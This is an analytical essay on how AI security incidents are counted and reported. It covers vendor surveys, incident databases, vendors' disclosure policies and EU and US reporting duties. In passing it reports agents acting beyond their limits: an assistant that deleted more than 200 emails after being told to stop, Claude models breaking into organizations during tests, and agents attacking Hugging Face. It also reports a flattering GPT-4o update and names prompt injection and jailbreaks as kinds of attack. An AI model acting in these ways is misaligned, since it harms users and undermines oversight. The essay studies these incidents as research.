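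The 2026 press release contains a similar comparison. IBM reports that 85 percent of organizations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models can do, against 64 percent after a breach. The 64 percent is a share of all 602 organizations, while the 85 percent is a share of the 356 that already knew about such models, out of 456 that answered a follow-up questionnaire. If none of the other 100 planned to spend more, the share of the 456 would be about 66 percent, almost the same as after a breach. It may be higher, since some of the 100 could have had such plans, but the 21-point gap comes at least partly from leaving them out.

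Other companies then build on the result. Kiteworks, which sells a product for controlling what AI systems can reach, refers to "a 92% access-control failure rate" and advises regulated companies to treat the figure as "a sector-wide benchmark". It isn't a failure rate for a sector, or even for Ponemon's sample. The closest figure to a failure rate is the 60 percent of organizations that didn't report using access controls on AI. A company without controls that compared itself to the 92 percent benchmark would seem ordinary, when most of its better-run competitors may have them.

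Summaries of the 2026 report also contain mistakes. In *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the law firm Baker Donelson writes that 68 percent of organizations with an AI-related incident had no AI governance policies, but that figure covers the whole sample. Security Management's headline gives the average cost of a breach as $6 million, which was the average for AI-driven attacks. The overall average was $4.99 million. Joos writes that about one in five affected companies were attacked through a compromised connection or a misconfigured cloud service, but IBM reports 27 percent for each. The line under the original chart states who answered, so readers can check a percentage there before relying on it.

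### The case for surveys

Still, confidential interviews uncover incidents that other methods miss. A company that wouldn't tell a journalist about a breach may tell an interviewer who doesn't record its name. Wang and colleagues searched the web and found 72 AI agent incidents that had harmed real users worldwide in nearly two years. Ponemon found that about 126 of only 602 organizations had an AI-related breach in a single year. The definitions differ, and IBM's category includes models that aren't agents, but most of the 126 breaches have probably never appeared in the press.

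Alternatively, respondents may have applied the label loosely. About 19 of the 78 affected organizations in 2025 reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. Such an attack can look like a long series of ordinary questions, so recognizing it would take good logs and some expertise. All of these organizations may have recognized one, but some may have chosen an unfamiliar term from a list because data had leaked from a system that used AI. Nobody can check without the organizations' identities or documents.

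The direction of IBM's finding is plausible whichever explanation is right, because tight permissions limit what an attacker can achieve. But the surveys can't show how much difference access controls make, and a company needs to know that to choose between access management and, say, better checks on its training data.

Vendor surveys are better evidence of how often a safeguard is absent than of whether its absence caused an incident. If only 40 percent of organizations use access controls on their AI models and data, in a sample that probably leans toward careful organizations, then many companies are running AI systems that too many people and programs can reach. This conclusion doesn't require a risk ratio, though it still relies on self-reporting. Respondents only have to describe their current systems, not judge what caused a past failure, and a company can quickly check whether it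 has these controls.

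## What independent databases count

Public databases of AI incidents avoid some of the problems with vendor surveys, because each record describes a particular event and readers can check its sources. According to Mengesha and colleagues, in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Both draw mainly on news stories, and probably on many of the same ones. Much of the difference in size seems to come from how each database turns events into records, which also determines whether a record contains anything about safeguards.

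### From a news story to a record

In February 2026, an AI assistant running on software called OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and didn't stop when she told it to. Wang and colleagues, who seem to be describing the same event, report that the assistant had been told only to suggest deletions. It lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, and it then deleted more than 200 emails.

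An event like this enters the AI Incident Database only if somebody reads about it and submits a report. A human editor then either creates a new incident or adds the report to an existing one. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the OpenClaw case as Incident 1542, which the database added at least two months after the event. Each record has a title, a description, a date, the system involved, the organization that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed or nearly harmed. No core field covers causes or safeguards. Editors can add causes through optional classification schemes, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records contain only the core fields.

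The database had 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to the same paper. By mid-May it had 6,173 reports, according to its director (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), and by the end of July its incident numbers had reached 1,618. A fairly small group determines what it contains. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of submissions, mostly by passing on stories they happened to read.

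The OECD's monitor collects incidents from the news automatically. At its launch, the OECD described it as scanning 150,000 news sources. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the steps in use since November 2024. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event and tags them by topic. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and a larger one sorts the rest. Both models process Event Registry's summary of the event rather than the articles. By September 2026, the OECD website showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. A cause appears in an entry only if the generated text happens to mention one.

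The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its records from the AI Incident Database and relabels them with a language model. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives two reasons for automating such work. The number of reports may outgrow the human editors, and a model can relabel old records whenever someone devises a better scheme. The tracker labels causes only by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The OpenClaw deletion would get the same labels whether or not the assistant had needed approval to delete anything. Because the tracker and the database contain the same events, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

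Language models may be good enough to assign simple labels of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues had a model and several people decide which records described injuries involving self-driving vehicles. The model agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.69 against 0.56). But the test was tiny, and a kappa of 0.56 means that people often disagree even about what kind of event a record describes.

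### Collections built for security

Security researchers keep collections with more technical detail. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, publishes ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its case studies break each attack into steps and include researchers' exercises as well as real attacks. MITRE also runs a scheme through which organizations can share anonymized incident reports with each other, but outsiders can't use it to count incidents. The AI Vulnerability Database lists weaknesses instead of events. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 weaknesses and 10 reports in it, and their example report concerns biased analysis of film reviews.

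The Agent Incident Registry is closer to what a study of safeguards needs. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from court records to vendors' security notices, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each has a source they could open and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such a source. One record may cover a single deletion or a malware campaign with thousands of victims.

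| Source | What one record is | What gets in | Who assigns the cause | Is the safeguard's state recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, with the reports about it | Alleged harm or near harm that someone submits and an editor accepts | Nobody, unless someone fills in an optional scheme | No core field |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles | Events that a language model classes as incidents or hazards | A language model, in prose | Only if the prose mentions it |
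| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A relabeled incident from the AI Incident Database | Whatever that database contains | A language model, in broad categories | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | A case study of an attack or exercise | Cases that illustrate attack techniques | MITRE and contributors, who describe the attacker's steps | No standard field |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or vulnerability | Agent-related events with a quotable source | A human curator, who codes the mechanism | Yes, but unknown for 80% of records |
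| ROGUE-AI | An incident in which an agent's action did harm or served an attacker | Reports confirmed against a detailed source | Two language models, with a third to settle disagreements | Only through one of its nine cause labels |

### What never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

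The share of incidents that reach the database is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If half pass each of the six stages, the database will contain one in 64, or about 1.6 percent. If only a tenth of data thefts pass the first stage, because victims rarely notice them, while half of deletions still do, the database will contain about 0.3 percent of thefts and 1.6 percent of deletions. The ratio of deletions to thefts will then appear five times as high as it is. Wang and colleagues' 72 incidents with real-world harm include 32 cases of lost data and only 10 of disclosed data. Agents may lose data more often than they disclose it, or their owners may be more likely to notice when data is lost.

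News judgment adds another bias. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that journalists prefer incidents that are novel, emotional or deadly, so databases will tend to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. Many access control failures are of this kind. For example, if an agent shows a salesman a few payroll files, the company will change a setting and newspapers won't report it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and didn't record the country or language of each event, so they can't measure how much they missed.

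Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters of incidents in the database as measures of frequency, since they partly reflect what the editors researched. Reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo. The group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse has 11 incidents worldwide. A similar search for misconfigured agents would presumably find more cases involving them.

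### Duplicates, composites and demonstrations

The OECD monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same incident may become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. Coverage of a serious incident can last for months. Anthropic published its three explanations of the Claude break-ins over six weeks, which could easily have produced several entries about the same events.

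Mengesha and colleagues searched for chatbots and self-harm in the United States and found 77 matching OECD entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern rather than one event), three individual cases remained.

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but a single entry can cover many victims. For investment scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), the same researchers found 21 entries for 2025, with between 23 and 970,166 instances of harm. Counting entries would give a fraud against one pensioner the same weight as a campaign against thousands.

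Demonstrations cause a different problem because they can make a safeguard look effective when it has hardly been tested. In the Agent Incident Registry, 285 of the 487 records are researchers' demonstrations or flaws that researchers reported to vendors, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The other 202 come from actual use, and 179 of them involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues keep the two apart, but a reader who combined them might notice this pattern among generative AI agents that acted:

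| How independently the agent worked | Records | With real harm | Records from actual use | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 | 6 |
| Needed approval for important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 | 2 |
| Partly autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 | 40 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 | 30 |

Requiring approval may well reduce harm, but we can't tell from these records. The harm rate in the third column drops from 54 percent to 8 percent for agents that needed approval, but nearly all the records about those agents are demonstrations or reported flaws, which almost never involve harm. Among events from actual use, harm was common at every level, and the registry has only two such events for agents that needed approval.

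One prolific researcher can also change the totals. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 records in this table. Without those records, the share with real harm rises from 24 to 31 percent.

### More incidents or more attention

Wang and colleagues counted 63 eligible incidents in all of 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77. The count may have risen because agents became more error-prone, companies used more of them, or journalists became more interested in such incidents.

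To tell them apart, somebody would have to know how many agents were in use and what they could do. Self-driving cars show how much such a denominator can matter. American operators have to report certain crashes to a federal agency, and reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate, partly by extrapolation, that the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. By that estimate, crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, even though the total nearly doubled. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for agents, such as the number of sessions in which an agent was able to delete live data.

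The same researchers tried to estimate the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, but concluded that the evidence was too poor. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second, and the OECD monitor had three and four. In Verizon's case files, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The total number of attempted attacks, which would be the denominator, was even harder to find because attackers don't report their failed attempts.

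Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are still more trustworthy than totals, because a stable bias cancels out. If a database records 2 percent of incidents every year, its entries double when incidents double. But if its share rises from 2 to 4 percent, its entries double even if the number of incidents stays the same.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that the bias may change over time. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The proposal describes the second effect as probably much larger, in which case the databases understate the growth in incidents. This seems plausible for familiar failures such as invented legal citations, but less so for agents that delete data, which were still newsworthy in 2026.

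The OECD partly corrects for the growth of AI news by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly tracks the share of coverage for 14 themes, including cyberattacks. These figures still measure media attention, so a month of stories about chipmakers' stock prices would lower them even if AI agents were no safer.

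Mengesha and colleagues recommend that anyone counting from either database define the type of incident precisely before searching, then have a person check the matches for fragments and composites. They would treat the result as a minimum, compare it with an estimate of exposure, and give no answer if the plausible range is more than a hundredfold. They think even a database with some duplicates gives a reasonable minimum for most harms, because so many incidents go unreported.

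An incomplete database can give a minimum number of incidents, but not a minimum percentage. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents, 30 of them due to missing safeguards, and another 900 were never reported. Missing safeguards caused at least 30 incidents, but their true share could be anywhere from 3 percent (30 of 1,000) to 93 percent (930 of 1,000).

### How a company's explanation enters the record

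*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* is the OECD monitor's entry on the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations during hacking tests. The entry's generated summary attributes the break-ins to "misconfigured test environments", as does a separate generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident.

This was Anthropic's main explanation in July. But the entry also mentions a temporary halt in training and organizational changes, so it is probably based on news stories published after the company's August 31 post. By then Anthropic had also blamed two problems with the models themselves. Neither problem is in the entry, nor is the fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

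The explanation passed from Anthropic to journalists, from their articles to Event Registry's summary, and from there to a language model. None of these steps required anyone to see the logs. A researcher who found the same cause in Anthropic's report, several newspapers and an OECD database might think several sources agreed, although they would all be repeating Anthropic's early account.

The monitor's entries don't consistently favor companies. Its entry on the Kiro outage attributes the outage to a malfunction of the AI system, although Amazon blamed user error. This entry may differ from those on the Claude incidents because the Financial Times had its own sources inside Amazon, while reporters on the Claude incidents had to rely mostly on Anthropic.

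More careful databases can also adopt their sources' explanations. Kumar and colleagues prefer original sources, including vendors, and acknowledge that a quotation proves only that the source made the claim. Wang and colleagues also look for the company's own account where there is one. They can then test the stated cause in a rebuilt environment, which at least shows when it doesn't produce the harm.

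Searching the OECD's text for causes would also mix very different events. Another OECD entry attributes a leak at ClarityCheck, a face-search service, to misconfiguration. The company had left more than 9 million facial images in an open database. A search for "misconfigured" would return this leak alongside the Claude break-ins, although the images could leak without an AI system doing anything.

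### One question for every source

The table below gives the figure from each source that comes closest to the share of AI security incidents traced to a missing or misconfigured safeguard. It includes the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which questions a random sample of organizations.

| Source | Closest figure | Whom or what it describes | Can it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
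| IBM's 2026 study | 92% lacked proper access controls (116 of 126) | Organizations with a data breach that involved an attack on their AI | No. It shows what victims lacked, without showing that this caused the breach |
| ROGUE-AI | 29% had "unchecked authority" as root cause (21 of 72) | Agent incidents that harmed real users or third parties | Partly. The label covers missing approvals and limits, but only when no other label fits better |
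| Agent Incident Registry | None | Public reports about agents | No. Most sources don't mention how safeguards performed |
| AI Incident Database | None | Submitted reports of harm or near harm | No |
| OECD monitor | None | News about incidents and hazards | No |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | None | The AI Incident Database's records | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | None | Selected attacks and exercises | No |
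| UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey | None for AI | A random sample of UK organizations | No, though its design could supply a base rate |

IBM's 92 percent and ROGUE-AI's 29 percent describe almost entirely different events, so they don't contradict each other. IBM's figure covers only attacks, and 62 of Wang and colleagues' 72 incidents had no attacker, so at most 10 could belong in IBM's category. IBM also counts each organization once, however many incidents it had, while ROGUE-AI counts each incident.

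IBM's interviewers and Wang and colleagues' labelers could record the same event differently, and both records would be correct under their own rules. Suppose an attacker's email gets an agent with access to every mailbox to forward confidential files. The company might tell IBM's interviewers that it lacked proper access controls, while Wang and colleagues' labelers would choose "untrusted instruction".

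IBM's figure is best read as an upper bound. Missing access controls can't have caused more breaches than the number in which they were missing, so they caused at most 92 percent if respondents judged their controls correctly. ROGUE-AI's figure is closer to a lower bound for its own 72 incidents, because another 23 are labeled "wrong target" and an approval step might have prevented some of those too. This lower bound is uncertain because language models assigned the labels and sometimes disagreed. Even together, the two figures barely narrow the range of possible shares for AI security incidents in general.

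The choice of database can also determine whether missing safeguards are counted. McGregor's slides separate security incidents from misuse and accidents, but treat misuse as a security incident if the model was "not supposed to service this request". Under that rule, a phishing email written by a chatbot is a security incident if the chatbot was trained to refuse such requests, but only misuse if it had no restrictions. A count of security incidents would therefore leave out the cases in which this safeguard was missing.

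The sources also disagree about types of attack. In IBM's 2025 study, about 19 organizations reported model inversion (the reconstruction of training data from a model's answers), and about 13 reported prompt injection. Wang and colleagues found two cases of prompt injection that did real harm in nearly two years, and they have no label for model inversion. They were unlikely to find any cases of it, because they count an incident only if an agent took an action through a tool, and a model under this kind of attack just answers questions. The Agent Incident Registry doesn't list inversion among its main types of trigger, though 113 of its records are in an "other" group that could include some cases.

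Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis that seems closer to IBM's results. Of the 500 attacks it covers in a dataset connected with MITRE ATLAS, 53.6 percent exploited weaknesses in the model, 35.2 percent in the data and 11.2 percent in deployment. But another study they cite found only 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined, so many of the 500 are probably not documented attacks on real victims. Even if model inversion attacks are common, victims may rarely disclose them, so the public records can't show whether IBM's respondents used the term too loosely.

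### What a fair comparison would take

Ponemon, which conducts IBM's interviews, could also ask whether each breach became public. If 6 of the 126 affected organizations said yes, databases built from public reports could contain at most about 5 percent of these breaches.

Epidemiologists often estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one database has 100 incidents, another has 60, and 30 are in both. The first database contains half of the second's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were about 200 in total (100 × 60 ÷ 30).

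The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases compiled from the same news badly violate this assumption. A famous incident will be in both and an unreported one in neither, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that their 115 duplicates can't be used to determine how many events nobody disclosed. Comparing a public database with confidential interviews would work better, but that requires matching incidents between the two, and Ponemon collects nothing that identifies an organization.

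Even a complete list of incidents would not show how common the same gaps are among companies that had none. The UK survey could help because its random sample includes organizations without a breach. It doesn't yet provide a third measure because its 2025 edition doesn't separate attacks on AI systems from other cyber breaches and attacks. Adding a question about such attacks would yield few cases. If 1 percent of 2,000 businesses had an AI security incident, the sample would include 20. If 12 of those 20 lacked access controls, the estimate would be 60 percent, give or take about 21 points. Using all 2,000 responses, the survey could estimate the share of businesses without access controls to within about 2 points. IBM's study lacks this base rate.

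Insurers may be able to link data on safeguards and incidents sooner. An insurer can ask about a customer's AI systems and safeguards when it sells a policy, before anyone knows whether there will be an incident, and it later learns which customers make claims and which don't. To compare customers fairly, it would need to know which agents each customer ran, what those agents could access and how much the customer used them. It would also need dated evidence of the settings and the same definition of an incident for every claim. Companies that buy insurance aren't a random sample, and small losses may never become claims, but the insurer could still compare incident rates with and without a given safeguard. If claims and public databases used the same incident numbers, researchers could also measure what share of insured losses becomes public.

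## What gets disclosed, and to whom

An insurer can count only the losses its customers report. Regulators, vendors and newspapers also depend on somebody telling them, and many incidents are never reported. The case of the office agent that replaced the paper supplier's account number with a criminal's shows how an incident can go unreported.

### How an incident drops out of the record

The office may notice nothing until the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. The bookkeeper then looks up the change and finds the clerk's name beside it, because the agent was using the clerk's account. Unless somebody checks the agent's logs, the office will record the loss as a typing mistake or ordinary invoice fraud, and nobody will ask about AI safeguards.

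If the office does trace the change to the agent, it will probably complain to whoever sold it the agent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had trouble with a product. Of these, 81 percent told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer, and 10 percent told a government agency. Businesses may behave differently, but a business also has a reason to keep the problem private, because its own customers might hear about it.

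The vendor might then refund the loss in exchange for silence. In the shorter, peer-reviewed version of the same study, Wei and Heim (2026) note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public. Companies that fear a lawsuit may also deliberately write less down. If the office does this, even someone with full access to the files may be unable to establish later how the agent was set up.

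Some incidents are reported in confidence to a regulator or an industry group, so outsiders can't count them. Others are made public without their cause, as Ezell and colleagues found with EchoLeak. Researchers can count these but can't tell which safeguard failed.

AI incidents that organizations keep to themselves are hard to count because they are not on file anywhere. Even in a confidential survey, some respondents won't admit to hiding a breach.

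Other industries give a rough idea of how widely incident reporting can vary. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. These collisions are hard to miss and rarely anybody's fault. Fear of blame matters more in medicine, where 72 percent of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report. A company whose AI agent has leaked customer records is probably more like the physician than the pilot, but neither figure can be used as a reporting rate for AI incidents.

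### Reporting a flaw instead of an incident

Software companies have an older system for reporting weaknesses. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the vendor gets an agreed period to repair it before the researcher publishes. Many vendors also pay for valid reports through bug bounties. A published flaw usually gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which started in 1999, so that people discussing or repairing the flaw can be sure they mean the same one. EchoLeak's identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

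A count of causes based on CVE entries would be biased in the opposite direction from IBM's survey, whose interviewers asked customers about gaps in their own controls. Each CVE identifier belongs to a flaw in a product, so the entries mostly record faults that a vendor or software maintainer has to fix. If a customer gives an agent too much access, the product is working as designed, and the mistake normally gets no identifier.

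The system also suits AI poorly. The position paper *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024; since revised) argues that adapting existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Its most serious objection is that coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to make a repair, and many attacks on AI have no full repair. The researcher must then either publish a method that attackers can use or leave customers unaware of the risk. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organizations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that developers can use them all the next time they strengthen their systems. Batching would also give vendors time to restrict access in other ways.

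A conventional bug usually recurs whenever someone repeats the same steps, but a model may leak data on one attempt and refuse on the next nineteen. Meta's policy excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and Piao and colleagues found that five vendors gave similar reasons for rejecting reports. This rule keeps out reports that engineers can't check, but it gives too little weight to intermittent failures, since an attacker can keep trying.

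The model may also have changed by the time an engineer looks at the report. A company can update a model on its own servers without its customers doing anything, and a user who reports a flaw may not be able to see which version was running. Even the developer may not know what an update did. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each beneficial-looking when considered separately, had combined to cause it.

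Bieringer and colleagues also question whether a list of AI weaknesses is worth keeping. Nearly every model is open to the same few kinds of attack, and each kind can take countless forms, so they think reports should record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit. How serious a weakness is depends on where the model is used. An attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but only annoying at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

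Reports can also fail to distinguish between attacks that different safeguards would stop. A thief can steal a model by copying its file, or by asking it many questions and training an imitation on the answers. Bieringer and colleagues note that practitioners tend to treat both as a leaked model. Access control should stop the copying, but it does little to stop the imitation if the thief is a paying customer. If a report mentions only a stolen model, readers can't tell whether access control failed.

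Some security engineers think AI flaws need no special treatment. They say that if an attacker obtains private data, the vendor should pay for the report and fix the problem, whether the method was SQL injection or prompt injection. This works well when the reporter can point to stolen data or an unauthorized change, but less well when they can show only that a model sometimes misbehaves.

### What AI vendors accept

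Piao and colleagues took their 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each vendor's disclosure policy. Only 48 had one that mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorization | 8 | 0 |
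| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small (the 71 percent of policies that accept prompt injection, for example, are 10 out of 14), but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors accept a flaw when its description includes what an attacker gains, and often exclude it when the description covers only how the model behaves. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent fully. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but less so for an agent that can change files other people use.

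A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its disclosure policy doesn't mention them. The policy of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, didn't mention AI flaws, but the company fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Researchers can't know beforehand whether a company will accept such a report, so some may not bother to send one.

The study also compared the policies with recorded incidents and academic research. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, but compared only the 320 that involved vendors in their sample. They also sorted 359 papers from four security conferences by topic, although they give the number as 260 in their abstract.

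Discriminatory or toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only about 5 percent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and manipulated inputs, which together made up less than 10 percent of the incidents. The research papers also concentrated on technical attacks.

Piao and colleagues see a possible mismatch between what vendors accept and what goes wrong, but acknowledge that the database's reliance on the press may explain part of it. A company can quietly fix a technical flaw, while offensive chatbot answers are easy to photograph and share.

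Their conclusion that vendors were slow to update their policies is also uncertain. They say the software company Asana was the first to accept prompt injection, in 2020, but give both March and June as the month. The year is probably wrong too, because programmers only started using the term in 2022.

### Duties to report

Bug reports are mostly voluntary, but some incidents have to be reported by law. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's rule concerns illegal content. The table shows the main European and Californian duties that can apply to AI security incidents, including two laws that weren't written for AI:

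| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Must it give a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No | The provider must investigate, but the Act lists no safeguards to report on |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No | Not expressly |
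| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The same, for companies that signed the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | No | Yes, with a root-cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Only as anonymized totals, from 2027 | No |
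| EU data protection law | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | Usually not | No, only the nature of the breach |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice, then a final report | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Usually not | Yes, the likely threat or root cause of a severe incident |

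Article 73 of the EU AI Act may have little effect for now. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the Commission's final guidance to apply from the same day. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until those dates, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on, even if Article 73 itself already applies. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and concerns models, so the postponement shouldn't affect it.

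Article 73 covers causation, but mainly whether the AI system caused the harm. The company must report once it has established such a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, which gives it a reason to blame something else. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error" and "not AI", and a company that made the same argument about a high-risk system might conclude that it had nothing to report. Usefully, the company must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

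The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring the information needed to count failed safeguards. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, under which companies would report the "chain of events" and a root-cause analysis. They object that the EU hadn't explained how to conduct the analysis or what evidence to use. The final version, from July 2025, adds that the analysis should cover any failures or circumventions of the company's safeguards. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. It also covers only the companies that develop the most powerful models, and outsiders don't see their reports.

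California's form is much shorter. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but doesn't have to name a cause. The law probably didn't require reports on the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026, since nobody is known to have been hurt. The state's first anonymized summary, due in 2027, may contain very few incidents.

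New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers of the largest models to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as an incident if it showed an increased risk of catastrophic harm, so a failed safeguard could have triggered a report before anyone was hurt. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

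The office's loss would probably fall outside all these rules. Purchasing isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, nobody was injured, and a company's account number isn't personal data. The agent's vendor might have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act if it learned that a criminal was exploiting a flaw in its product. But that law mostly excludes services delivered only over the web, and the vendor would probably learn of the attack only if the office told it.

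The exact wording of a disclosure duty can greatly change what companies report. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data-breach laws by Kesari (2023). Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI law that exempted incidents caused by "user error" might have a similar loophole.

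More reporting laws don't necessarily produce better counts. At the federal level alone, 22 US agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. Anyone who wants a national total has to merge reports that use different forms and definitions.

### Confidential reporting on the aviation model

Wei and Heim compare reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The best-known system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. A pilot who makes a mistake can send a report to NASA, which removes the identifying details. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. NASA is easier to trust because it doesn't regulate airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975,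 including warnings of hazards that no other source had revealed.

Confidential reports are especially useful for near misses. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. If the office's clerk sees the false account number on the confirmation screen and rejects it, there is no loss to report under most laws. A record of that event would still be evidence that confirmation works, but when people report only harm, safeguards enter the record mostly when they fail.

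Aviation's reporting system doesn't always transfer well to other industries. American railroads have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI companies would be hard to recruit too, because they compete fiercely and guard technical details. Unions also helped set up some of the aviation programs, and AI company staff have almost none. Aviation reports also concern a single industry, while the same AI model may be used in hospitals, banks and schools.

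The comparison has another limit for AI security, because Wei and Heim leave out incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. Their lessons therefore apply better to an agent that deletes a database by mistake than to one that a criminal tricks. Those lessons still cover many cases, since most of the incidents that Wang and colleagues found to have harmed real users had no attacker. Unlike a pilot's report about a confusing runway sign, a report of an attack creates risks whether or not it is published. Publishing the method may help other criminals, but keeping it secret leaves other customers exposed to an attack that may already be under way.

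Confidentiality also makes causes harder to check. Anthropic's explanation of the Claude break-ins changed between July and September, and METR disagreed with OpenAI about why its agents attacked Hugging Face. Readers know about both because the accounts were public. If the companies had sent them to a confidential office, its statistics might still contain the companies' original explanations. Fully anonymous reports are worse because investigators can't ask the reporter questions.

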